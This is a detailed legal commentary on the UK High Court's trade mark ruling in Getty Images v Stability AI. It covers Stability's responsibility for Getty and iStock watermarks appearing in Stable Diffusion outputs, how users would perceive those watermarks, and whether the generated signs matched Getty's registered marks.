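A Stability witness, Ms Hodesdon, explained that on DreamStudio and the Developer Platform, Stability's software checked the prompt, ran the model and then checked the result for harmful content. The customer received either the picture or an error message. The software also looked for celebrities' names and changed the prompt where necessary, to prevent realistic fake pictures of public figures. Stability could therefore intervene before a customer saw anything, although nobody suggested that it had used these checks to catch watermarks.

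From v2.0 on, Stability had also chosen the training data and any filters, trained the weights and written the code that users downloaded. Lindsay Lane KC, for Getty, asked Professor Brox whether so many different prompts produced watermarks because Stability had failed to remove Getty's watermarked pictures from the data. He replied, "Yes; that is my guess."

The last step relied on a point both sides agreed on, that nobody wants a watermark. The judge accepted Getty's argument that users therefore had no real control over when one appeared, and that only Stability did. Terms and conditions that made users responsible for their pictures did not change this, even if users had read and remembered them, because the terms could not alter what Stability had done.

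"Control" has an unusual meaning here. Stability could influence how likely a watermark was through its choice of data, its filters and its decision to release the model, but nobody there could predict which picture would have one. The CJEU's test allows for indirect control, so it could cover this kind of influence, but the earlier cases concerned people who knew which sign they were dealing with.

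Stability's position differs from that of the garage in *Daimler*, which escaped liability because independent businesses had kept its old advertisements online without its consent. Like the garage, Stability did not want the sign to appear, and its staff had worked to remove watermarks from later training data. But the sign came from a model, not an independent business, and Stability had chosen to offer that model to the public.

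The judge also found that the use was in the course of trade. Stability provides Stable Diffusion as part of its UK business, and its witness Mr Auerhahn confirmed that users pay for DreamStudio and the Developer Platform. Stability argued that this was private use by consumers, but the judge rejected the argument because it depended on users having total control. Auerhahn's evidence about payment did not cover people who downloaded v2.x, and the judge did not separately discuss how Stability profited from them.

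Finally, Stability argued that it could not be putting pictures on the market "under" the watermarks, because people saw the watermarks only after choosing the model. The judge rejected this too, relying on the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Iconix*, which concerned how people see a trade mark after a sale.

The judge's reasoning fits v2.x better than v1.x. She agreed with Getty that Stability was "the entity that trained the Model", but researchers from CompVis had trained v1.x, and she had already found that Stability's part in developing it was not enough for direct liability. She reasoned that Stability took responsibility for v1.x, including its training data, when it offered the model on its own services. That rule is sensible for a company selling access to a model, especially one whose staff had noticed the watermarks before the launch, but it depends much more on the decision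 to supply the model than on control over what the model had learned.

Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, expects creative industries to take some comfort from the judge's emphasis on developers' "absolute control" over training data. The judge's full phrase was "absolute control and/or responsibility". The reference to responsibility matters because Getty succeeded on the iStock marks only for v1.x.

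### Objections to the ruling

In *Trademark infringement and AI*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025) calls the finding on responsibility "complex and controversial". Many operators of complicated online services have built a system that runs automatically and caused harm they could have prevented. He points out that courts in other areas of law have treated these facts as important but not necessarily enough for liability. He also says that earlier cases did not deal with systems trained to respond autonomously and unpredictably.

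The first objection has some force. Almost any developer could do more to prevent a particular output, so a test based only on that ability would make developers responsible for nearly everything their models produce. Filtering is also less effective than Getty's argument implied. The judge accepted Getty's submission that Stability could have filtered out watermarked pictures to "ensure" that the model did not draw watermarks, but the experts had told her that even the best filter misses some pictures.

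But the judge also relied on Stability supplying the pictures or the model as part of its business, and on the sign being on the product itself. An online service that carries a customer's defamatory message is in a different position, because the customer wrote the message. The judge's analysis rests on trade mark cases about who uses a sign, although Sookman describes her as focusing mainly on the "safe harbours" of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which protect some online services from liability for their customers' material. Cases about defamation or telecoms companies would have been of limited help, because she was deciding whether Stability had done what the Act prohibits.

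The unpredictability of AI models is harder to weigh. Sookman notes that people who use AI systems have been refused copyright and patents because their contribution to the result was too remote, and he takes this as a sign that responsibility for AI output is unsettled. But the refusals support Getty on the narrower issue of whether the user controls the picture. If typing a prompt is too remote from the picture to make someone its author, it is hard to treat the same prompt as complete control over a watermark. Even so, neither the user nor the developer may be using the sign, since trade mark law does not guarantee that someone will be liable whenever a mark appears.

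Other lawyers have welcomed the ruling or seen it as a natural step. Mondaq's *Commentary on the Getty v Stability judgment* calls the finding against Stability "far from peripheral", even though the infringement was limited. Lewis Silkin accepts that Stability had more control than Google in *Google France*, and describes generative AI as completely different from the keyword advertising of the 2000s. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in copyright law, an adviser to the CJEU has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model.

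A higher court may not examine the reasoning soon. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains that after the judge refused permission to appeal, Stability could only ask the Court of Appeal directly. Getty's own appeal is about copyright.

### Models that run on the user's own computer

The judge applied her conclusion to every method of access for which Stability was responsible, including downloads of the v2.x models. The table compares these methods with the v1.x downloads.

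| Route | Who offered it to users | Who ran the model | Could Stability check each picture? | Could Stability be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.x download | CompVis | The user | No | No |
| v1.x through the programming interface; v1.4 on DreamStudio | Stability | Stability | Yes | Yes |
| v2.x download | Stability | The user | No | Yes |
| v2.x through Stability's own services | Stability | Stability | Yes | Yes |

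Holding Stability responsible is hardest to justify for the v2.x downloads. Users run the downloaded model on their own computers, so Stability neither receives their prompts nor sees the images. The CJEU said in *Coty* that only someone with control over the use can effectively stop it, and Stability cannot stop a watermark from appearing in an image made on a user's computer. The judge acknowledged that Stability had less control over these users, who can change the code and train the model further. But she held that it had done more than create the technical conditions for the use, because it had trained the weights and written the code.

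Holding Stability responsible seems right for an unaltered copy of the model, because Stability made all the decisions that caused the watermark before the user downloaded anything. A company whose printers occasionally added another firm's logo to the page could hardly blame the owner for printing. The argument weakens as the user changes more of the model, and the judge did not say how much alteration would make the user responsible.

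The result also depends heavily on who publishes the files. A person who downloaded v1.4 from CompVis and another who downloaded v2.1 from Stability could have seen a similar watermark on a similar picture, but only the second download could lead to a claim against Stability, because Getty chose not to argue joint liability. A future claimant could make that argument, so a developer that funds a model and lets a university release it cannot be sure of escaping liability.

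### Prompts that ask for a brand

Getty had agreed not to rely on pictures from prompts that contained its marks, so the judge did not have to decide who is responsible when a user asks for a brand by name. Taylor Wessing says it is unclear whether the developer would still be using the mark then. The law firm Finnegan (2026) likewise thinks it is not yet clear how courts will treat trade marks in other AI output, because this case concerned a watermark that users did not want.

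Parts of the judgment suggest that whether a user asked for an output affects who is responsible for it. In an earlier appeal hearing, Getty's barrister had said that users who prompt the model for child sexual abuse images commit the offence, and that users also choose the prompts that lead to other pornography, violence or propaganda. Stability argued that users must then also be responsible for watermarks from harmless prompts. The judge replied that users can get a watermark without asking for one. She added that whether people see themselves as responsible for a picture may depend on whether they tried to generate it.

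Stability also argued that people who typed "news photo" knew they were using the model outside its intended scope, and so accepted responsibility for the result. The judge rejected this because use outside the intended scope is not misuse, and users would not consider themselves responsible for a watermark they neither expected nor wanted. She did not say who would be responsible if a user had asked for the mark itself.

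If a user asked for a handbag with a famous fashion house's logo, the argument that nobody wanted the mark would no longer apply, because the user would have chosen the sign, much as the advertisers chose their keywords in *Google France*. Stability would still have trained the model and supplied the picture, and on its own services it could block the logo's name as it already did with celebrities' names. A court could find that Stability had behaved actively but that the picture was not its own commercial communication.

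That would leave the brand owner worse off than in *Google France*, where the advertisers were businesses that trade mark owners could sue. A person who makes a picture for fun is not acting in the course of trade, so the fashion house might have nobody to sue unless someone later sold the picture or used it in business. Courts might hesitate to accept that result, particularly since, as Taylor Wessing points out, developers may be keen to filter out unwanted watermarks but less keen to filter out other brands.

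Chatbots raise a similar problem, because users often want brand names without knowing which ones they will get. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who asks which running shoes to buy. An answer without names such as Nike or adidas would be of little use. The firm thinks claims over such answers would face other difficulties even if the developer were using the marks. Most of these brands have registered their marks for shoes, not AI output, and naming a product to discuss it may be an honest use that the law allows. This could change if brands start paying for recommendations.

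An American case shows that a request for a brand's product need not excuse the developer. Publishers including the Toronto Star sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, alleging that its model invented articles and put the publishers' names on them when users asked for particular articles. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss the trade mark claims, as Sookman reports. She was deciding only whether the allegations, which also covered Cohere's use of the marks in advertising, were plausible under American law. But the users in that case had asked for a real article, and had not asked Cohere to put a newspaper's name on something the newspaper never wrote.

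### Models that others retrain or host

Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own pictures, and publish the result. The judge mentioned this possibility but did not decide who would be responsible for a watermark from such a model. Her reasoning suggests that responsibility depends on which training caused the watermark. If someone fine-tunes a model that didn't previously produce watermarks on watermarked pictures, that person has chosen the data, and *Daimler* would support Stability's argument that it should not be responsible for an independent party's decision. If the watermark was already in the weights that Stability released, Stability remains a cause of it, though the person who published the new version also chose to pass it on.

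The ruling on v1.x suggests that other companies that run Stable Diffusion for their customers could be liable even though they did not train it, because Stability became responsible for CompVis's model by offering it on Stability's own services. The ruling on v2.x downloads suggests that Stability could be liable too, as the developer that trained and published the weights. The judge did not say whether Stability and the company running the model could both be using the same sign at once.

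These arrangements matter because they are common. According to an Everypixel Journal estimate that Stability itself relied on, the great majority of pictures came from outside Stability's official channels. For many of those pictures, a trade mark owner would have to find out who had trained the model, who had changed it and who was running it.

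## What users would take a watermark to mean

Getty had shown that Stability was responsible for the watermarks, but it also had to show what users would take them to mean. Putting another company's name on a product infringes its trade mark only if consumers are liable to take the name as a sign of where the product comes from, or of a business link with the name's owner. In its preview of the ruling, Taylor Wessing called this one of the most important issues in dispute. If Stability won on it, all of Getty's trade mark claims should fail. If Getty won, it had a good chance of proving confusion too, because the two questions overlap.

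Stability argued that users would see a watermark as a by-product of how it had trained the model. Mrs Justice Smith accepted that many users knew this, but found that a significant proportion of them would still infer a link with Getty.

### Three groups of users

In *Lidl v Tesco*, a 2024 decision that the judge followed, the Court of Appeal described the average consumer as a range of people of different ages and backgrounds, rather than one imaginary person or a statistical average. The range leaves out people who are careless or excessively careful. Getty therefore needed to show only that a significant proportion of users would misread a watermark, not that most would.

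According to Taylor Wessing's preview, Stability initially described users as technically competent, especially those who downloaded the model or used the programming interface. Getty described them as members of the general public who would ask friends or relatives for help if they could not run the model themselves. By closing arguments, both sides accepted that there were at least three groups of users, one for each way of accessing the model.

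People who download the model need technical skill and a powerful computer, although Professor Farid thought any modern laptop or desktop would be enough. These users include companies that build Stable Diffusion into their own products, such as design tools. Developer Platform users need somewhat less skill but must still run code. Farid said DreamStudio users need "no special technical knowledge".

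The judge found that a significant proportion of people in the first two groups would know that watermarks came from the training data. Some DreamStudio users would know this too, but a significant proportion would not.

The sides also disagreed about how closely users look at their pictures. Getty said that business users would give them moderate attention and the general public little. Stability said that everyone would give them "the highest degree of attention", because the model's purpose is to make pictures to order. The judge decided that all users would give at least moderate attention, and that some, such as people making a picture for a work presentation, would give more. Users who look more closely are more likely to notice a misspelt watermark, but they can't learn that way whether Getty had licensed anything.

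### People who see someone else's pictures

Getty wanted the court to recognise a fourth group, people with little technical knowledge who had asked someone else to download the model or had seen a watermarked picture made by a friend or colleague. These people would have helped Getty's case because they would not have read a model card or accepted any terms of service, and might not have known that an AI model had made the picture.

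Trade mark law can protect people who see a product after someone else has bought it. The UK Supreme Court's *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL (Respondent) v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another* (2025) concerned footwear with a logo that the owner of the sports brand Umbro said was too similar to its own. The court held that a judge could consider how the logo looked to someone standing nearby and looking down at another person's feet, and that such a person's confusion can count even if it never affects a purchase. But the situation has to be realistic and representative.

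Mrs Justice Smith found neither of Getty's situations realistic. Anyone who needed help to download the model would also struggle to run it, and Hugo Cuddigan KC, for Stability, said, "You have DreamStudio for people like that". The judge said she had seen no evidence of people getting this kind of help. Someone had downloaded the models for Emma Varty, Getty's solicitor, but Varty was preparing evidence for a lawsuit and was not an ordinary user.

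The judge found the question of sharing more difficult. She accepted that people often share the pictures they make, and that people at work may make them for that purpose. But they want pictures that look good, so they would have little reason to share one with a watermark across it. The Reddit users who had posted watermarked pictures did so to point out how odd the pictures were, and most of their audience already knew about AI models.

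Getty also relied on evidence from its witness David Stanley that designers sometimes copy watermarked previews from its website into a draft, and later use the watermark to find the original picture and buy a licence. The judge did not think this would happen with Stable Diffusion, because a designer who had generated a picture would know where it came from. She also criticised Getty for raising the fourth group so late. It was not in Getty's formal statement of its case, and the written opening argument had only one line about people being shown pictures.

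This part of the ruling depends on the watermark being unwanted. Taylor Wessing says users might well show others a picture of a famous-brand bag. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) makes the same point about a popular character. In such cases, people who had never used the model could be important to the claim.

### Whether earlier reading counts

Getty argued that the judge should consider only what was on the screen when the watermark appeared. It relied on cases in which judges had warned against letting other information excuse an infringing sign. In one of them, *PlanetArt v Photobox*, the judge gave the example of a trader who tells customers that his branded goods are fake. The trader still infringes the trade mark, even though no customer is deceived.

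*Shorts International v Google*, a 2024 case about YouTube's short videos, seemed to help Getty more directly. The judge considered the YouTube logo, which was always on the screen, but not the fact that viewers had reached the videos through the YouTube app.

Stability relied on *Specsavers v Asda*, in which the Court of Appeal told judges to consider "all the circumstances" likely to affect how the consumer sees the sign. Mrs Justice Smith agreed with Stability that this included things the user had seen earlier. For example, a shopper who sees a sign in an Asda supermarket already knows from entering the shop that they are in Asda.

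She distinguished the YouTube case because some viewers there would see the videos on another person's screen, without having opened the app themselves. She had just rejected a similar group for Stable Diffusion. Losing the fourth group therefore also hurt Getty by making it easier for Stability to rely on what users had read before they made a picture. The wider legal question is still open. In another 2024 case, *Lifestyle Equities*, the Court of Appeal called it difficult and left it for a case in which the answer mattered.

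Stability won this legal argument but gained little from it, because the judge then had to decide what users would have read and remembered. An appendix to her judgment, on the National Archives website, sets out what they would have come across on each route.

| Group | Would probably have read | Would probably not have read or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| People who download the model | The model card and the download pages | The licence |
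| Developer Platform users | The terms of service, at least quickly | The licence; the details of the terms |
| DreamStudio users | The terms of service and the licence, at least quickly | The details of either |

People who download the model have a practical reason to read the model card, because it helps them choose a version and run it. The licence made users "accountable for the Output", but it was long and dense, and they could download the model without opening or accepting the licence.

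Stability argued that a reasonably careful person would read the licence. It cited a recent case about the Morley's chicken shops, in which the Court of Appeal said that the trial judge should not have focused on drunk customers. Stability said the court should likewise ignore people who do not bother to read terms and conditions. The judge saw no sensible comparison between the two. A particularly rigorous person might read the licence, but the law only requires the person to be reasonable.

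Oddly, these findings mean that the least technical users look at the licence while programmers do not, because DreamStudio's terms told users that they must review the licence and the other routes had no such requirement. This is not a very convincing account of how people behave, but it mattered little because the judge held that even users who had read that they were responsible for their pictures would not feel solely responsible for a watermark they had neither asked for nor wanted.

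### Why an informed user might still assume a licence

Stability's better argument was that users who understood the technology would recognise that the watermark came from the training images. There was good evidence of such users. One Reddit user explained that the model drew the watermark because it had seen it "on enough images in its training data". In December 2022 a Mastodon user asked for a drawing of the northern lights but received only night-time photographs with Getty watermarks. The user wrote that the model "overfits a bit", meaning that it sticks too closely to its training pictures. Even the DreamStudio customer who complained to the support team about watermarks in February 2023 said they already understood the cause.

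The judge accepted that such users were unlikely to think Getty had supplied the picture. But they could still wrongly think Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability for training. The better they understood why the watermark appeared, the surer they would be that Stability had used Getty's pictures, but they would still have to guess whether Getty had given permission.

The judge thought that a significant proportion of DreamStudio users would mistakenly believe either that a watermarked picture came from Getty or that Getty and Stability AI had some kind of arrangement. She agreed with Getty that these users would assume a company of its size had given permission.

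Taylor Wessing was surprised by the finding about the more technical users, and suggests that the judge may have wanted to stop AI developers from escaping liability just because the public knows that most training data is unlicensed.

The firm has good reason to be surprised, particularly about people who download the model. Someone who knows how developers train these models probably also knows that they often collect pictures from the web without asking. The judge had found that people who download v2.x would read its model card, which names LAION-5B, a public list of web pictures, as the source of the training data. Those users have less reason to assume that Getty had granted a licence, though the card does not prove that Getty had refused permission.

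The date also matters because the judge assessed infringement from each version's release, and both v1.x and v2.x came out before Getty announced its lawsuit in January 2023. Until then, a user had less reason to doubt that the companies had a deal. Anyone who read about the lawsuit would know that they did not. Before the ruling, Taylor Wessing had wondered whether the risk of infringement might change as people learned more about AI. On the judge's reasoning, the risk could disappear if users learned that Getty had not licensed its pictures, but knowing how the model works would not be enough to remove it.

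### What real users had written

The best evidence that anyone had assumed a licence was a message an American user sent Getty in October 2022 about a prompt that often produced iStock watermarks. The user asked whether the pictures were "legal to use in my projects" and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. Getty replied that it had no affiliation with Stable Diffusion. The user answered, "I kind of assumed as much", but asked what explained the pictures if there was no licence.

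Stability said the second message showed that the user had never believed there was a connection. The judge disagreed, because the user had been confused enough to write to Getty and was still asking for an explanation. Both readings are possible, because in the first message the user assumes there was a licence, but in the second the user seems to have doubted it all along. In the High Court ruling refusing Stability permission to appeal, the judge said it was not enough that another judge might have read the message differently.

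Other messages are weaker evidence that users assumed there was a licence. The American who wrote to Getty in August 2022 accused AI companies of using pictures "without the consent of copyright holders". A Reddit user who noticed the iStock watermark was "not sure istock will approve those generated pictures". The judge cited this comment as a sign that users saw a brand message in the watermark. The user recognised the brand but seems to have doubted that iStock had given its approval.

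She also quoted a user who asked why the model drew such accurate watermarks and whether it might reproduce other copyright material. The user appears to be the person who had used Playground, the service unconnected to Stability. The question is good evidence that some users did not know why watermarks appeared, but it does not show that the user thought Getty was involved.

The judge did not hold the small number of licensing queries against Getty, since most users would discard a watermarked picture. That explains why few users asked about licensing, but it does not show what they believed. Her finding therefore depended heavily on her view of how users would react, and she said Getty's case matched her own impression.

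Trade mark law lets judges rely on common sense in this way for ordinary goods and services. They can do so more easily for someone typing a prompt into DreamStudio than for a programmer running v2.1 on their own computer, so the finding about DreamStudio users is stronger.

### Where people expect to see a brand

Stability also argued that people know where to look for a brand. On clothes, they look at the label at the back of the neck or the crest on the chest. Online, they look at the web address and the page title. DreamStudio's address contained the name of the service, the top of the page added "by stability.ai", and a large Stability logo appeared when users logged in. While a picture was loading, DreamStudio's logo appeared in the space where the picture would go. Stability said that users would expect any partnership with Getty to be announced in the same way.

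To support this, Stability's lawyers showed Stanley a page of trade show photographs on Getty's website, including one of a sign reading "intel ai". Stanley agreed that nobody would think they were on Intel's website or dealing with Intel. The judge found the comparison unhelpful because the context was so different. The Intel sign was something a photographer had seen at the event, like the football badge on the England shirts shown on the cards in *Trebor Bassett*.

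Stability's comparison has some technical support, because Stable Diffusion generates the temple garden and the grey banner in the same process, making the banner as much a part of the picture as the trees. But trade mark law is concerned with how the sign looks to the user. The banner lies across the scene, much as it does on Getty's own previews, and a viewer has no reason to think it was an object in the garden.

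The judge accepted that DreamStudio users would know from Stability's website who ran the service, but this did not rule out a connection between Stability and Getty. The argument that users knew whose service they were using was weaker for the Developer Platform, because there was no evidence that they saw any logo when they received their pictures.

Stability then argued that everyone knows a watermark is meant to make a picture unusable until somebody pays for it. The judge thought this helped Getty, because a DreamStudio user who knew it might well take the watermark as a warning that the picture was subject to a licence. When Stability asked for permission to appeal, it added that people who discard a watermarked picture are not looking at the watermark as consumers. The judge found no evidence for this, and saw no reason why a user could not take the watermark both as a reason to discard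 the picture and as the name of the company that held the rights.

Stability also argued that watermarks were so rare that users would have made many pictures without one before they saw one, and so would not infer a licence from a single watermarked picture. But neither side had measured how rare watermarks were, and the judge had no basis for assuming that a user would see many unmarked pictures first.

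### Pictures that look wrong

Stability's last main argument was that users could tell from the pictures themselves that they were not real photographs. Many of those in evidence showed distorted faces, missing or extra limbs, or the same person twice. The photographer Thomas Barwick, whose company was one of the claimants, said he had not seen any that he would confuse with real images.

The judge did not think an ordinary user would look at the pictures the way a professional photographer does. She also pointed to pictures from v2.1 that did not look obviously wrong, including the musician and the Japanese temple gardens. The picture of two girls hugging merely looked badly centred. The iStock examples were illustrations, so they did not need to look like photographs.

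Stability had called the illegible line where Getty prints the photographer's name a "red flag", but this did not persuade her either. Stanley said it might surprise customers, but that they were busy and missed a great many things. None of the Reddit users had shown interest in it.

The judge accepted that the more distorted the watermark or the picture, the more likely users are to realise that Getty has no connection with it. She gave the example of a picture posted on Reddit in October 2023, whose watermark was so unclear that a Getty witness called it only "very reminiscent" of the real one. Taylor Wessing expects this part of the ruling to divide opinion. CMS notes that garbled watermarks and the website's own branding could reduce confusion but would not eliminate it.

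The judge concluded that v1.x and v2.1 had produced watermarks that users would see as trade marks. DreamStudio users might think that Getty had supplied the picture, and users on all three routes might think that Getty was connected with Stability, for example through a training licence. These conclusions applied only to watermarks that were clear enough, on pictures that did not themselves rule out a link with Getty, because the model generates each watermark afresh.

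## Whether the marks were identical or confusingly similar

Mrs Justice Smith accepted that users could take a clear watermark for a trade mark. Getty still had to show how closely the generated watermarks matched its registered marks and whether those registrations covered AI-generated pictures.

Stable Diffusion generates each watermark afresh, so the judge could not make a single comparison with the registered mark, as in most trade mark cases, where the defendant puts the same logo on every product. The High Court said that a mere "splodge" was unlikely to support any claim, but that the potential for a claim grew as the watermark became clearer. Nobody could examine every watermark that UK users might have received, so the judge relied on four sample pictures, which Getty chose after Stability declined to take part.

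| Picture | Watermark | Who made it | Version | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceships | iStock | Getty's legal team, with a downloaded copy | v1.2 | "Vector art spaceship" |
| Dreaming | iStock | A member of the public, route unknown | Unknown | Included "vector art" |
| Barack Obama | Getty Images | Getty's legal team, with a downloaded copy | v2.1 | A verbatim Getty caption |
| Japanese temple garden | Getty Images | A member of the public, who posted it on the Hugging Face page for v2.1 | v2.1 | "japanese temple garden with blooming sakura and kami" |

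### The test for an identical sign

For double identity under section 10(1), the sign may differ from the trade mark only in ways that the average consumer may not notice. The judge had examples from earlier cases. "Web-Sphere" was identical to the registered word WEBSPHERE despite the hyphen. A logo that had lost the dot under its first letter might also count as identical, but one in a noticeably different script, or with another name added, might be only similar. The court considers how words sound as well as how they look.

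Courts apply the identity test strictly because an owner whose mark has been copied less exactly can still use section 10(2) by proving confusion. This works well when a defendant uses one fixed sign, but it is awkward for a model that can spell a name correctly in one picture and wrongly in the next when only the starting noise has changed. Two people who type the same prompt could therefore receive watermarks that fall under different provisions of the Act.

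The form of Getty's registrations helped its case a little. Four of the five are for words alone, so they cover those words in any typeface. The fifth covers the Getty Images logo in any colour, with the name as one lower-case word, partly in bold. The pale lettering of the watermarks therefore made no difference. Edward Cronan, one of Stability's barristers, argued that blurring and extra letters were more than a change of typeface. The judge agreed in general, but she had to check whether the four samples contained any blurring or extra letters.

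### The iStock watermarks

The spaceships picture has a repeated pattern of iStock watermarks, some partly hidden behind the ships. Stability argued that this made the watermark part of the scene. The judge did not think this would change how the average consumer saw the word, and some of the watermarks were in full view. She found the sign identical to ISTOCK in look, sound and meaning, and did not understand Stability to seriously disagree.

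The judge reached the same conclusion about the dreaming picture, the "vector art" picture from January 2023. She had refused to guess which model version produced it, so it could not prove what any particular version had done, but she accepted it as an example of the watermark that a "vector art" prompt could produce.

Each picture makes up for a weakness in the other. The spaceships picture came from a known version of the model, but Getty's lawyers made it for the case, and the judge had already said that their tests could not show exactly how a watermark would look to a real user. The dreaming picture shows that at least one member of the public received a clear iStock watermark from a similar prompt, though perhaps from a different version.

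The link between the spaceships picture and Stability is also indirect. Getty's team had downloaded v1.2, and Stability was not responsible for v1.x downloads. The court had approved testing by sample, and the same weights should produce the same kind of watermark wherever they run, but DreamStudio offered v1.4, not v1.2. The judge knew that "vector art" had also produced iStock watermarks from v1.3 and v1.4 in Getty's tests, which makes it reasonable to extend the finding to DreamStudio. She did not compare those watermarks with the registered mark because she thought the chosen samples were enough.

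### The Getty Images watermarks

The watermark on the Obama picture was the clearest of the Getty Images samples. It had an apostrophe after the final "s" and, unlike the registered words, no space between "getty" and "images". The judge thought neither difference affected the sound or the meaning, and both would go unnoticed. A garbled version of the line where Getty prints the photographer's name appeared under the watermark. Stability argued that consumers would see this line as part of the sign, so the sign was not identical to the mark. The judge treated the line as part of the sign's surroundings.

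The judge would have found the watermark on this picture identical to both the words and the logo. But the prompt was a verbatim Getty caption, and she had already rejected such prompts as unrealistic. She found no evidence that a realistic prompt had ever produced such a clear Getty Images watermark, and left the picture out of the comparison.

The remaining example was a picture of a temple garden. Its prompt was certainly realistic, but the watermark seemed to read "imaiges". Getty described the extra "i" as a hardly discernible shadow that might belong to the scene behind it. The judge looked at the picture on her own screen and found the letter no fainter than those around it. It changed both the look and the sound of the word, and she decided that a moderately attentive consumer might well notice it. The sign was therefore not identical to either the words or the logo.

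Whether the marks were identical was a close question, since people often read familiar names without checking each letter. But an added letter is a bigger change than a hyphen or an apostrophe, and the judge had good reason not to loosen the strict test for identity when Getty could still rely on a likelihood of confusion.

Stability also showed her six other Getty Images watermarks from pictures made by members of the public. Getty objected that Stability had enlarged them and taken them out of context. None of the watermarks was identical to a registered mark. One was so blurred that Getty had already stopped relying on it, and the other five had obvious extra letters or, in one case, an "m" with three arches.

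iStock may have passed this test when Getty Images did not partly because its name is shorter. As a rough illustration, which does not come from the court, suppose that a model draws each letter correctly 90% of the time and that mistakes in different letters are independent. It would then spell the six letters of "iStock" correctly in 53% of watermarks, but the eleven letters of "gettyimages" in only 31%. Models do not really draw letters one at a time, so these percentages mean little, but a longer name does give a model more chances to make a mistake.

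### The "news photo" pictures that nobody compared

Getty had other pictures that might have met both requirements. The judge had accepted "news photo" as a realistic prompt, and Getty's tests with that prompt had produced Getty Images watermarks from both v1.x and v2.x. Getty had chosen none of these pictures as a sample.

In closing arguments, Jessie Bowhill, one of Getty's barristers, said that if the judge looked beyond the four samples, she should consider all 101 pages of watermarks from Getty's tests. The judge refused because most of them came from prompts she had rejected. Getty had also not identified any "news photo" picture or explained how its watermark compared with the registered marks, so Stability had had nothing to respond to.

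After the judge sent both sides a draft of her ruling, Getty called this a material omission. It asked her to consider 17 more of its test pictures under sections 10(1) and 10(2), or to let both sides make further arguments. She refused again, because a trial "is not a dress rehearsal" and Getty had had every opportunity to raise the pictures there.

Her refusal was fair to Stability, but it limits what readers can infer about the model from her conclusion. She wrote that there was no evidence of real-world use of a sign identical to the Getty Images marks. That is true of the pictures she compared, but she had not compared the "news photo" pictures, so the judgment does not show whether any of them had a correctly spelt watermark.

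The omission hurt Getty most on v1.x, the versions with the most admitted watermarks. The judge had found that UK users of v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4 received Getty Images watermarks, but neither of the Getty Images samples came from those versions. She therefore made no finding of infringement for them, even under the less strict test of confusion. Getty's claim on its main brand failed for these versions partly because of the pictures it had chosen.

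### Whether the registrations covered AI pictures

Double identity also requires the defendant's goods or services to be identical to those for which the mark is registered. Getty said that Stability's goods were "synthetic image outputs" and that its service was providing them. Stability conceded only that these were similar to the goods and services covered by Getty's registrations, one of which dates from 2001.

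A trade mark registration keeps the meaning it had when it was made, but it can cover a new kind of product if its wording is broad enough. The judge cited a 1932 case about a record company that had registered its mark for everything in a class drawn up for the Great Exhibition of 1851. Talking films did not exist when the company registered its mark, but the court ordered them removed from the registration because the company had not used the mark for them. That order made sense only if the old wording covered talking films.

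However, courts read vague descriptions of services narrowly, because the trade mark owner is responsible for any ambiguity. In *SkyKick v Sky*, the Supreme Court held that "cloud migration" was not an "electronic mail service", even though the two were connected. The judge therefore had to decide whether image generation was a new way of providing a service covered by Getty's registrations or a different service.

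The judge went through the registrations phrase by phrase, and the table gives her main conclusions. "Hosted" means DreamStudio and the programming interface, where Stability ran the model.

| Registered wording | Mark | Identical to Stability's goods or services? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable digital illustrations and graphics | ISTOCK (UK819) | Yes, for "vector art" pictures by any route |
| Digital imaging services | ISTOCK (UK297); GETTY IMAGES (UK005 and the logo, UK925) | Yes, hosted only |
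| Digital media and content, including images, stored electronically or downloadable | GETTY IMAGES (UK859) | Yes, by any route |
| Electronic delivery of images over a computer network | GETTY IMAGES (UK005) | Yes, hosted only |
| Photographs | GETTY IMAGES (UK005 and UK925) | No |
| Online search and retrieval of images | GETTY IMAGES (UK859) | No |
| Access to pictures through an interactive database | GETTY IMAGES (UK005) | No |
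| Photocomposing services | ISTOCK (UK297) | No |

Hosted use and downloads differ in what Stability supplies. On DreamStudio, it runs the model and delivers a picture, so it provides both a service and goods. When someone downloads the model, the service is releasing the code and weights, and the user's own computer makes the picture later. The judge held that the picture was still the same kind of goods.

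Getty argued in closing that the generated pictures were "photographs", since some users call them that. The judge rejected this partly because Getty had raised it too late. She also compared it with an earlier case about whether jam was a "dessert sauce". People sometimes put jam on a dessert, but the trade does not regard it as a dessert sauce. In the same way, a generated picture does not become a photograph just because users call it one. Photocomposing was an even worse fit, because it is a way of setting type by photographing letters onto film.

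"Digital imaging services" was harder to interpret, and neither side gave the judge evidence of what the phrase meant. Cronan said it would have meant editing and processing digital images in 2003, the date he used for the ISTOCK registration. The judge repeated that date, although her own list of registrations gives 2009. She thought the core meaning also included creating "a digital representation of the visual characteristics of an object", and that Stable Diffusion was a new way of doing this.

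This reading is open to question, because an invented spaceship is not an object whose appearance someone has recorded, and the court in *SkyKick* warned judges against extending vague terms. But the iStock result does not depend on this reading. Stability accepted that the words "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics" were clear and that "vector art" pictures came very close to digital illustrations. It argued only that people would not normally say they had "generated a digital illustration". The judge thought they might well say so, and the words covered the pictures however users had accessed the model.

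Getty had established that the iStock watermarks from v1.x were identical to its marks and used for identical goods and services, so it succeeded under section 10(1) without having to prove confusion. The section 10(1) claim for the Getty Images marks failed because the sign was not identical, although the goods and services were.

### Likelihood of confusion

Because Stability conceded similarity, Getty met the first requirement of section 10(2). The judge then had to weigh all the relevant factors together, in what lawyers call the global assessment, to decide how similar the watermarks were to the registered marks and whether they would mislead a significant proportion of users.

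Judges assume that consumers see a mark as a whole, rarely compare it side by side with the original, and rely instead on an imperfect memory of the original. Confusion is more likely when the original is highly distinctive. A close resemblance between the marks can make up for a weaker resemblance between the goods, or the other way round.

These principles all helped Getty. Both sides accepted that Getty's marks were highly distinctive. The judge found the watermarks on the spaceships, dreaming and temple garden pictures very similar to the registered marks. She considered the iStock watermarks identical, but found that they were very similar even if she was wrong about that. The goods and services were identical or at least very similar.

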